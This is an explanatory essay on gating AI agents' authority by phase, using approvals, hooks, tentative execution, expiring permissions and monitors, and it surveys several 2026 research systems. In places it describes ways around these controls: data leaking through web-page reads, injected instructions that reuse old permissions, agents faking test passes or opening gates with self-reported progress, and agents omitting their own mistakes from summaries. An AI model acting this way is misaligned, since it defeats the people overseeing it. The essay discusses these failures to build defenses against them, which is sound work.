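These categories can help determine how an action runs. *CASEL* (2026), a method for choosing how to execute an agent's actions, allows reversible changes to be tried in an isolated copy, but never irreversible commitments. It also allows for human approval of actions that are irreversible or can only be compensated for. *Parallax* (2026) relies on rollback for changes within its own system and recommends human approval before irreversible actions that affect anything outside it.

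### Reads and messages take effect at once

Quarantine works for medicine because patients can't take tablets that are still in a warehouse. Suppose the booking site had only one gate, at the end of the freeze. On Tuesday the agent reads 300 customer records while investigating a fault. On Thursday it emails 8,000 customers about a new feature. On Friday the manager refuses to release version 12, which keeps the new code off the website. But thousands of people have already read about a feature they won't get, and the 300 records may be in the agent's notes or the model provider's logs.

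Rolling back an agent's context removes the records from the text the model will read next, but not from any copies elsewhere. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats the context as something a system can always roll back, because the system can cut off everything after a certain point. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that even a rolled-back transaction can leave lasting traces.

An agent can also send data out by opening a web page. An attacker can trick it into adding a customer's phone number to the address of a page it opens. The request looks like an ordinary read, but the owner of the page receives the number.

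Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that, once an agent has read any data, requires approval for every action that could send data outside, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recordings of earlier agent runs, including 29 in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The rule would have paused that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that pauses only writes. The 11 additional catches all came from treating web visits as possible leaks. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the rule would have raised the number of approval requests from 1,895 to 1,904.

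This is a small burden for the added protection, though the recordings can't show whether a person would have refused the requests. The booking site needs similar checks in every phase, both before the agent reads customer records and before any data leaves.

### Anthropic's example: one rule for each environment

The table of phases does nothing until software enforces it. In Claude Code, a *hook* is a script that runs before the agent uses a tool and can allow the action, pause it for confirmation or block it. Anthropic gives an example for an insurer's customer portal, which has three environments:

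| Environment | What happens when the agent tries to release a version |
|---|---|
| Development | The release goes ahead |
| Staging, for final tests | The person running the session has to confirm, unless an automated process is releasing code from the main branch |
| Production | The release goes ahead only with a change ticket that is approved for that exact version |

For a production release, the script takes the ticket number and version from the agent's request and looks up the ticket in the company's change system. If the ticket covers a different version, the script blocks the release. It also blocks any release tool it doesn't recognize.

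The ticket also makes the rule depend on the phase of the work. The same request fails during the freeze and succeeds once the release manager has approved the ticket. The manager can maintain a freeze by not approving any tickets.

When the system blocks a production release, it doesn't save the request, so the block isn't quite a hold. The agent has to try again with an approved ticket. The error message includes instructions for getting one, so a blocked agent has a legitimate next step.

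When an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to answer a confirmation prompt, so Claude Code denies the action. A company that wants agents to make releases overnight needs approvals recorded beforehand, such as the tickets.

Anthropic describes several weaknesses. The script identifies an environment by its server's name, and an engineer could name a server that controls production "deploy-dev". Anthropic therefore recommends that the production server check the ticket too. An engineer can also change the script's answer by changing the settings of the session it runs in. An engineer can switch off a hook in the project's own settings, but not one in settings that an administrator manages centrally. The agent also must not be able to edit the tickets.

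This hook applies only to release tools. The booking site would need separate hooks for refunds and emails. A hook also can't stop a program that reaches the payment service without going through Claude Code.

### PegasusAI Studio: one action that always needs approval

PegasusAI Studio, which Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, describe, lets scientists use coding agents to build and run large computations on shared computers. Its rules are simpler than the table for the booking site:

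- The agent can read logs and documentation freely.
- It can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking.
- It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, partly because it could otherwise change its own permissions.
- It must ask before submitting a workflow to run, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

Submission is a sensible place for a gate. Until then the agent is mostly editing files, but a submitted workflow can occupy many shared machines and use up computing time allocated to the scientist.

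The team distinguishes three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes; at "approve", the default, it acts but needs permission for riskier steps; and at "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. The team has not moved submissions to autopilot, even for resubmitting a workflow after a repair, because it first wants evidence that agents can do this reliably without correction. Studio records what happens after each failed run and asks users whether the agent's suggestion helped, but the team had no such feedback to analyze when it wrote the paper.

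Work can still move quickly with the gate in place. In one case, an agent was helping reconstruct the Event Horizon Telescope's image of a black hole when two runs failed because software packages were missing. With the user's approval, the agent rebuilt the packages and resubmitted the work. The third run completed all 55 jobs less than an hour after the first failure. The team selected this case, though, and most of Studio's users so far have been its developers and collaborators who already knew the underlying software.

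Studio relies on each coding agent's built-in permission system to ask for approval. The agent runs with the user's identity and credentials, so the job scheduler treats anything it submits as the user's own. An agent that bypassed its permission system could presumably submit work without approval, though it still couldn't exceed the user's access.

### Acting first and asking later

Agents often work faster than people can approve their actions. *AI Security Priorities* proposes letting an agent act tentatively before approval and rolling back its changes if a person refuses. Designers would have to decide which actions are reversible, how to limit the burden of rollback, and how to present a long chain of actions to a reviewer.

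*Cordon* is a working version of much of this idea. On the booking site, it would work roughly like this:

1. The agent edits files in a temporary copy. It sees its own changes, but the real files stay as they were.
2. The agent writes an email to customers. The system puts it in an outbox and doesn't send it.
3. The system checks the whole task, including which data the agent used to write the email.
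4. If the task passes and a person gives any approval it needs, the system applies the file changes and sends the email. Otherwise it discards both.

The developers built 45 risky workflows to test *Cordon*. Without protection, the agent carried out a forbidden effect in all 45. Methods modeled on existing defenses stopped 14 in time, and *Cordon* stopped all 45. *Cordon* discarded changes in a median of 4 milliseconds and left nothing behind, while an ordinary restore with the version control system Git left a median of 73 differences in the files.

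Waiting for approval slowed tasks modestly, from an average of 26 seconds without *Cordon* to 31 seconds with every request approved. But the approvals in this test must have taken only seconds. If a reviewer takes three minutes, the agent may have built a lot of work on a change that the reviewer then refuses. Limiting how far the agent can continue without approval would keep the amount of lost work small.

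Tentative execution works well for code and for emails that don't need an immediate answer. It doesn't help with customer records, because the agent has to read the real ones to learn anything from them. It partly works for refunds. The system can hold a refund in the outbox, but the agent shouldn't tell the customer that the money is on its way.

### The reviewer's hour

Suppose the booking site's agents produce 40 held actions an hour, and a reviewer needs 3 minutes for each:

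40 × 3 = 120 minutes of review per hour

At 40 approval requests an hour, the site would need two reviewers working without breaks. A single reviewer could handle 20 an hour, so 160 would still be waiting after an eight-hour day. It doesn't take many agents to reach this volume, since an ordinary task in Waghmare and Sufi's recordings would have led to about 1.6 requests, and 40 requests therefore correspond to about 25 tasks.

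Now suppose the system groups the same 40 actions into 4 bundles of 10, and each bundle takes 12 minutes:

4 × 12 = 48 minutes of review per hour

One person can manage that, but now spends an average of 1.2 minutes on each action instead of 3. Reviews can be this much faster without being less careful only if the actions have something in common. For example, if one fault charged ten customers twice, a reviewer could spend three minutes confirming the fault and 54 seconds on each refund. Ten unrelated actions would still need 30 minutes, and a reviewer who finished them in 12 would be checking less carefully.

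Real reviewers may take much less than three minutes, with poor results. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about agents' requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the reviewer saw | Median time | Unsafe requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 16 seconds | 55% |
| The exact inputs to the tool | 23 seconds | 43% |
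| The inputs, the user's original restriction and a full log | 39 seconds | 33% |
| The same facts, organized around the combined effect | 33 seconds | 24% |

More information clearly helped, though the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Holding more actions can make this worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* argues that all approval requests draw on the same limited attention, so a system that requires approval for every action may be less safe than one that requires it less often. Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files, and in 80 of them the user had set the agent to run without approval.

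Backups could reduce the number of requests, because an agent needs less supervision when someone can undo its changes. But in Waghmare and Sufi's recordings, saving files beforehand removed only one of the 1,904 requests in ordinary runs. They used backups only for additions to private files, which were rare in those tasks.

Automatic checks may do more. Hossain and colleagues also tested a monitor that blocked any request it judged unsafe or couldn't assess. For one agent, the monitor reduced the unsafe actions carried out from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks, but legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 104 to 100 out of 120. Reviewers could then concentrate on the unclear cases.

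Bundling lets a reviewer see related steps together. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so only someone who knows where the contents came from can see the problem.

But a bundle can hide problems too:

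- One refund of €4,000 is easy to miss among nine of €40.
- If the agent copies customer records in one bundle and emails the file in the next, neither bundle shows the whole leak.
- A short summary can omit the step that matters. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, Hossain and colleagues' improved display did no better than the full log, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each.
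- A reviewer who can only accept or reject the whole bundle may let one doubtful action through to avoid delaying nine good ones.

The booking site could reduce these risks by bundling only actions of the same kind, highlighting unusual amounts and recipients, and letting the reviewer remove individual items. Software that tracks the agent's actions should write the summary, since the agent could leave out its own mistakes. Dropping the column should never be part of a bundle.

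## Which assumptions hold for agents and which fail

The booking website's rules work only if the release manager, and not the agent, records each change of phase. They also assume that the agent preparing the release is much the same as the one the company tested. Film studios, drug manufacturers and software projects rely on assumptions like these, often without writing them down, because people and factories mostly satisfy them. Six of them matter for agents:

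| Assumption | Example from an older regime | Does it hold for agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the actor declares the phase | Debian's release team sets the freeze dates | Yes, if the agent can't supply the evidence itself |
| Permissions lapse when the phase ends | An artist's permission for a shot runs out after four days | Only if software removes them |
| People know the possible actions beforehand | A marketing authorization sets out how to make a drug | Not for actions, but mostly for effects |
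| The producer stays as it was when it qualified | A validated process makes every batch of tablets | No, so someone has to check again after a change |
| The releaser is independent and can keep up | A Qualified Person certifies each batch | Independence can hold, but the volume is often too high |
| One process has one current phase | A batch is either in quarantine or released | For each item, but not for the agent |

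### Who declares the phase

In a film studio, the next department receives the shot and will soon complain if it isn't finished, so the animator's word is never the only evidence that the animation is done.

An agent that reports its own progress can open the next gate for itself. This can happen without deception, because a model can be wrong about whether it has finished.

The usual repair is to keep the record of the phase where the agent can't edit it, and to change it only after certain events. PORTICO, a research system that Santos-Grueiro (2026) describes in *Lingering Authority*, gives coding agents temporary permissions and treats events differently depending on their source:

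| Event | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Tests that PORTICO launched pass | End a temporary permission |
| The workflow software moves to a new phase | End a temporary permission |
| An authenticated person approves or revokes something | Grant or end a permission |
| The agent writes that it has finished a subtask | Nothing |

LoopSkill, the system whose strict identifiers blocked many good repairs, has a similar rule. Every request to change the phase must include the caller's role and the version of the project record the caller expects. Zhao and colleagues explain that the software rejects the request if the record has changed in the meantime. Editing a status file does not change the phase.

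Test results are still weak evidence if the agent can edit the tests. This matters less in PORTICO, where passing the tests ends a permission, than at a gate before production, where a faked pass would give the agent access. An agent's own evidence is therefore much safer as a reason to reduce its authority than to increase it.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, put this idea into a formal model. The user sets a ceiling *B*, the set of all effects the agent could ever be allowed to produce. At any time *t*, the agent's actual authority is the part of the proposed authority that lies under the ceiling:

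P(t) = P_proposed(t) ∩ B

Good test results can justify using more of *B*, but only the user can enlarge *B*. If the agent can produce those results itself, the ceiling *B* is the only limit that protects against a hostile agent. A tighter guarantee needs evidence from outside the agent's control, such as an independent evaluation or a person's signature, so that someone other than the agent declares the phase.

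### Permissions that outlast their purpose

The older regimes don't always remove permissions on time either. CSAP, for example, makes a permission's timeframe optional. Leftover access does limited harm when people hold it, because an animator who has moved to another film has little reason to go back and edit the old one.

An agent may consider every available tool each time it plans a step, and instructions hidden in a document can steer it toward a tool it no longer needs. Some coding agents store a user's approval as a reusable rule that lasts across tasks and sessions, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026).

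PORTICO removes such permissions automatically. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a program:

1. The agent starts with access to one source file and its tests.
2. It finds that it also has to change a second file, and asks for access. The rules for this task list that file as a permitted extension, so PORTICO issues a *handle*, a token that works only for that file.
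3. The agent edits the file and the tests pass.
4. PORTICO cancels the handle and removes it from the tools the agent can see. The agent may remember the file's name, but it can't open the file without a new grant.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never revoked them. Both versions completed every task in ten runs. When the agent later tried to reread a file it no longer needed, PORTICO blocked all ten attempts and the other version allowed them all. In six further cases, a model received a malicious instruction to reuse an old permission to change a file, alter version control data or contact a network address. PORTICO blocked all six attempts and the other version blocked none. These tests show that the mechanism works, but not how often agents would misuse an old permission in ordinary work.

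Agents can also finish fewer tasks when their permissions end. On tasks that needed extra files, agents using PORTICO finished 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for agents that had a fixed list of permissions throughout. In a smaller set of runs on real projects, they finished 31 of 42, while agents whose permissions never ended finished all 42. Some runs failed because a permission ended too early and the agent either had no approved way to renew it or didn't ask. A blocked artist can phone the coordinator, but an agent needs a built-in way to ask for more time. Without one, the work may stop when a permission lapses.

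### Actions nobody listed

A drug factory repeats the same process thousands of times, so it can write down every step in advance. CSAP's templates also name the task, and usually the program, before an artist begins.

Agents choose their steps as they work. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes an agent that has to write tests for a new feature. It finds a design document on a shared drive, opens it with a PDF reader, and later hands the finished code to another agent that handles pull requests. Nobody listed those steps in advance, and the agent doing the work changed partway through.

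Ibrahim and Li conclude that listing every permitted operation is infeasible, and propose limiting which resources an agent can reach instead. For example, an agent might be allowed to edit proposals but not budgets. Each delegation can have conditions, such as expiring after ten seconds, and an agent that passes work to another agent must give it a narrower scope than its own. They prove that their rules can be added to an existing permission system without disturbing it, and they measure how much the rules slow it down, but they don't test how many harmful actions would get through. Limiting resources leaves a gap, since an agent that can reach the payment service could still issue incorrect refunds.

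Another approach is to refuse any action that isn't on the list. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, tested this with simulated trading. The system accepted an order for a permitted stock, but refused an order for options and an attempt to trade a "structured derivative", an action nobody had listed.

Refusing by default is less restrictive for an agent that invents its own steps if the list covers effects rather than individual steps. An agent could write many different scripts to change a customer's record, but all of them end in one of a few operations that the database accepts. The booking website's table needs only seven rows for the same reason. General-purpose tools such as a shell are harder to handle because one command can delete files, send data and install software. PORTICO tries to work out what each command would do.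 If it can't, it either blocks the command or requires explicit approval.

Even a complete list can go wrong when permissions run out after a certain number of uses, as they can in Thomas and Sandhu's task-based model. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, give an example in which an agent may delete object A once and object B once. The system looks through the permissions in order and uses the first one that fits. Somebody then widens the first permission:

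| | Permission 1 | Permission 2 | The agent deletes A, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Delete B, once | Delete A, once | A uses permission 2 and B uses permission 1, so both succeed |
| After | Delete A *or* B, once | Delete A, once | A uses permission 1, so nothing is left for B |

Although the agent now has more permission, a legitimate task fails because an early call used up what a later one needed. The change also unintentionally lets the agent delete A twice. Watching the agent delete B and then A would not reveal the failure, because that order still works.

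Agenra is a language for writing such permissions, with software that checks whether a change to them would break any sequence of calls that used to work. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 changes to test the software. It certified all 21 that preserved the existing sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. But a certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on emailing a report from one to two breaks no existing sequence, but it lets the agent send a second email.

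This problem is especially relevant to phase gates because their permissions change often. A release manager who loosens a rule halfway through a release could unknowingly block a later step. Agenra's proofs assume that the agent makes one call at a time, and a call that fails still uses up its permission.

### When the agent is no longer the one that qualified

A drug manufacturer has to evaluate any change to its validated process. An agent can change much more easily, even when its model stays the same. In *The Rollback Is the Product* (2026), software blogger paddo recounts how Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about its coding agent, Claude Code, to three changes: the company had reduced how much the model reasoned to save time, a bug was discarding some of the model's reasoning, and a new instruction to be less wordy made the code worse. Anthropic's own tests had found no decline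 before the release, and a customer who checked only the model's name might not have noticed the changes.

Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change that can make an old permission unsuitable:

| What changes | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's behavior | A new model, instruction or saved memory | Reassess the agent, and continue only if the permission covers this kind of change |
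| Its tools | A new password or network service | Work out again what it may do |
| Delegation | A new subagent | Give the subagent less authority, tied to its part of the task |
| The phase | A move from local testing to deployment | Switch to the permissions for that phase |
| What influences it | Text from a web page becomes a lasting memory | Record the source, and review before high-impact actions |
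| The safeguards | A weaker sandbox or approval rule | Stop until someone outside the agent's control approves the change |

Moving from testing to deployment changes which permissions an agent needs, even if the agent itself stays the same. A system that only watches for new models and tools would miss this change, so it also needs to check the phase.

In Zhang and Zhang's model, each permission comes with a list of the changes that leave it valid. Any other change suspends the permission, even if the agent's next action looks harmless. Tying the permission to the agent's exact state, as Loop Engineering ties an approval to an exact commit, works poorly here because an agent's memory can change with every task, and most of those changes don't matter. Zhang and Zhang have not yet measured how often permissions become unsuitable in practice, or how often their rules would interrupt useful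 work.

Shajari's *assurance-conditioned authorization* connects an agent's authority to the evidence that it can be trusted with a task. It works in four steps:

1. The owner sets a ceiling on what the agent may do.
2. The system stores evidence about the agent, such as test results, together with the conditions in which that evidence applies.
3. It checks which evidence still counts.
4. A policy turns the remaining evidence into current limits, which can't exceed the ceiling.

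A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if it meets two conditions:

counts(e, t) ⇔ valid(e, t) ∧ applicable(e, X(t))

*X(t)* is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Suppose a trading agent did well in tests during a calm market. If the market crashes, the test results are still genuine, but they are weak evidence of how the agent will trade now.

An agent's authority can therefore fall because the agent has changed or because its surroundings have. In Shajari's main test, the owner's ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the policy let the agent place real orders up to $10,000 in a simulated market. When the market entered a state unlike the one in the tests, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent could only propose practice orders for a person to approve. Its authority returned when the market went back to normal. Replacing the agent's model also reduced its authority,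 but changing a dashboard's color theme did not. The system also refused an order it had approved before the reduction.

How much authority an agent loses depends on the policy. Given the same evidence, a more tolerant policy let the agent keep placing real orders of up to $5,000.

These were scripted tests of a prototype, and the scripts included a signal to the system when the model or the market had changed. Such changes are likely to be harder to detect in practice. A supplier can update a hosted model without notice, and an agent's saved memories can gradually alter its behavior. Shajari's design would also reduce authority when monitoring software reports suspicious behavior, but the tests didn't cover this.

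Regular testing could catch some unannounced changes. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) proposes minimum scores that an agent must reach before approval, including 0.90 for both correctness and accurate tool use. A person must sign off before the agent goes into general use, and the agent automatically loses that status if its scores later fall too low. This retesting resembles the repeated audits of a drug manufacturer's suppliers. It would have helped with Claude Code only if the tests had measured the qualities that got worse.

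### Whether the releaser can keep up

Legal protections make it easier for the Qualified Person to refuse a batch, and Firefox's release managers can answer requests within about a day. Both arrangements depend on a manageable number of decisions.

Agents have quickly increased the number of changes. In June 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, announced that coding agents triggered more than half of the deployments on its service, up from less than 3% six months earlier. Vercel (2026) later reported that deployments triggered by developers' agents had increased 28-fold in a year.

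These figures need some caution because Vercel sells tools for coding agents, and its customers may have adopted them earlier than most companies. According to paddo, the service handles about six million deployments a day, including previews, which are trial copies that ordinary customers never see. The figures therefore show who starts changes, but not how many changes by agents reach the public.

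One fix is to send only the risky changes to people. At one of Vercel's events, Arthur Viegers of Cursor said that Shopify and Amplitude automatically review and merge 60–70% of their low-risk pull requests, while even a two-line change to the login system goes to a person. Cursor sells coding agents, and Vercel's summary has no data on how often these automatic merges cause problems.

Sorting changes this way saves a lot of time, but it makes the sorting step a gate. If the agent decides its own change is low-risk, an independent person might never see it. Fixed rules, such as requiring a person to review any change to payments or login code, would be safer. Mozilla already treats some parts of Firefox as riskier than others.

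Teams can also respond to a high volume of changes by skipping review. Faros AI's data on 22,000 developers show a 31.3% rise in changes merged without any review, according to paddo. The data don't establish that agents caused the rise.

The independence assumption is easier to restore than the speed assumption because agents can have their own accounts. As Ibrahim and Li argue, agents should never impersonate users. A second agent can also review the work from its own account, without being able to edit it, but it may miss the same mistakes as the first agent, especially if both use the same model.

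### One agent in several phases

A batch of tablets can't be both in quarantine and on sale, so it has only one phase at a time. Firefox as a whole doesn't, but each of its branches does.

The same approach works for agents. An agent might be repairing version 11 of the booking website while its subagents finish version 12 and start version 13. Each version can have its own phase, though no single phase would usefully describe the agent. Every request then has to specify the version it affects, so that the system can look up the rules for that version. If an action affects two versions, applying the stricter rule seems safest. Each subagent should also have permissions only for its own version, so that the one working on version 13 can't use the permission to release version 12.

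Working on several things at once also creates timing problems. For example, a release manager might declare a freeze just after the system allows a deployment but before the deployment starts. PORTICO's guarantees assume that the system handles requests one at a time or rechecks each permission just before the effect. Shajari numbers each successive state of the agent's authority. Each approval includes the number that was current when the system issued it, and the system rejects the approval if the number has since changed. If one program checks the number and another carries out the action, the agent's authority can still change in the short gap between the two steps. Closing that gap completely requires the service that carries out the action to check the number too, which Shajari's simulated broker did not do.

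Some resources, such as a database that versions 11 and 12 share, don't fit into a single phase. Their rules have to account for every version that uses them.

### Least privilege and sandboxes

Some security engineers might object that phases are unnecessary if an agent never has access to anything dangerous. They could limit its access through *least privilege*, which means giving an actor only the access its job requires, and a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach.

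This is a good argument when the agent never needs the access, as with Replit's agent and the live database. Time limits may also make little difference in routine work. Santos-Grueiro tested agents on 14 tasks from real Python projects, and they completed all of them without a forbidden action under every arrangement, including full access.

The argument is weaker when the agent needs dangerous access for part of the job. For example, a sandbox that lets an agent deploy software will usually also let it deploy too early.

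Santos-Grueiro also tested 17 scenarios that put forbidden files or services within easy reach of the agent. The agent did something forbidden in 82% of runs with a fixed list of permissions and in 86% with a sandbox, but never with PORTICO. The comparison favors PORTICO because the fixed list was the same for every task, while PORTICO enforced the rules used to score the runs.

A fairer comparison is with a version of PORTICO that gave the agent only the access each task needed at the start and never extended it, which is close to what most people mean by least privilege. This version also prevented every forbidden action, but agents completed only 21% of the tasks that required access to extra files, compared with 87% with temporary permissions. A fixed set of permissions tends to be either too narrow to finish the work or broader than most of the work requires. Changing the permissions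 as the work progresses avoids this problem, but least privilege then becomes a form of phase-gated authorization.

### Continuous work

Another objection is that agents work too continuously for phases to be useful. Vercel's *Agentic Infrastructure* describes agents that write code, open a pull request, check a preview and release the result to production without human intervention. If this takes ten minutes, a month-long freeze makes little sense.

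The objection holds for phases that follow a calendar. But the agent Vercel describes still works in phases, since it checks a preview before releasing anything to production. Each phase applies to a single change and may last only minutes. PORTICO's temporary permissions can be even shorter, covering just a few tool calls.

Companies with very frequent deployments have also added phases after deployment. According to paddo, Amazon installs a change on one machine, then in a small region, then in larger ones, and the full rollout takes most of a week. Vercel gives a new version to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each stage, so a full release takes at least a day.

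Stripe deployed its payments software 5,978 times in one year, or about once every hour and a half. It automatically reversed 1,100 of those deployments (18%) because they failed their checks. A gate can therefore operate at this speed, though Stripe hasn't said how many of the reversals were false alarms.

Agents work continuously, so it is impractical for a person to declare every phase. Software can move most changes from one phase to the next, as long as the agent doesn't control the evidence the software uses. People's attention is better saved for the few gates just before an effect nobody can undo.
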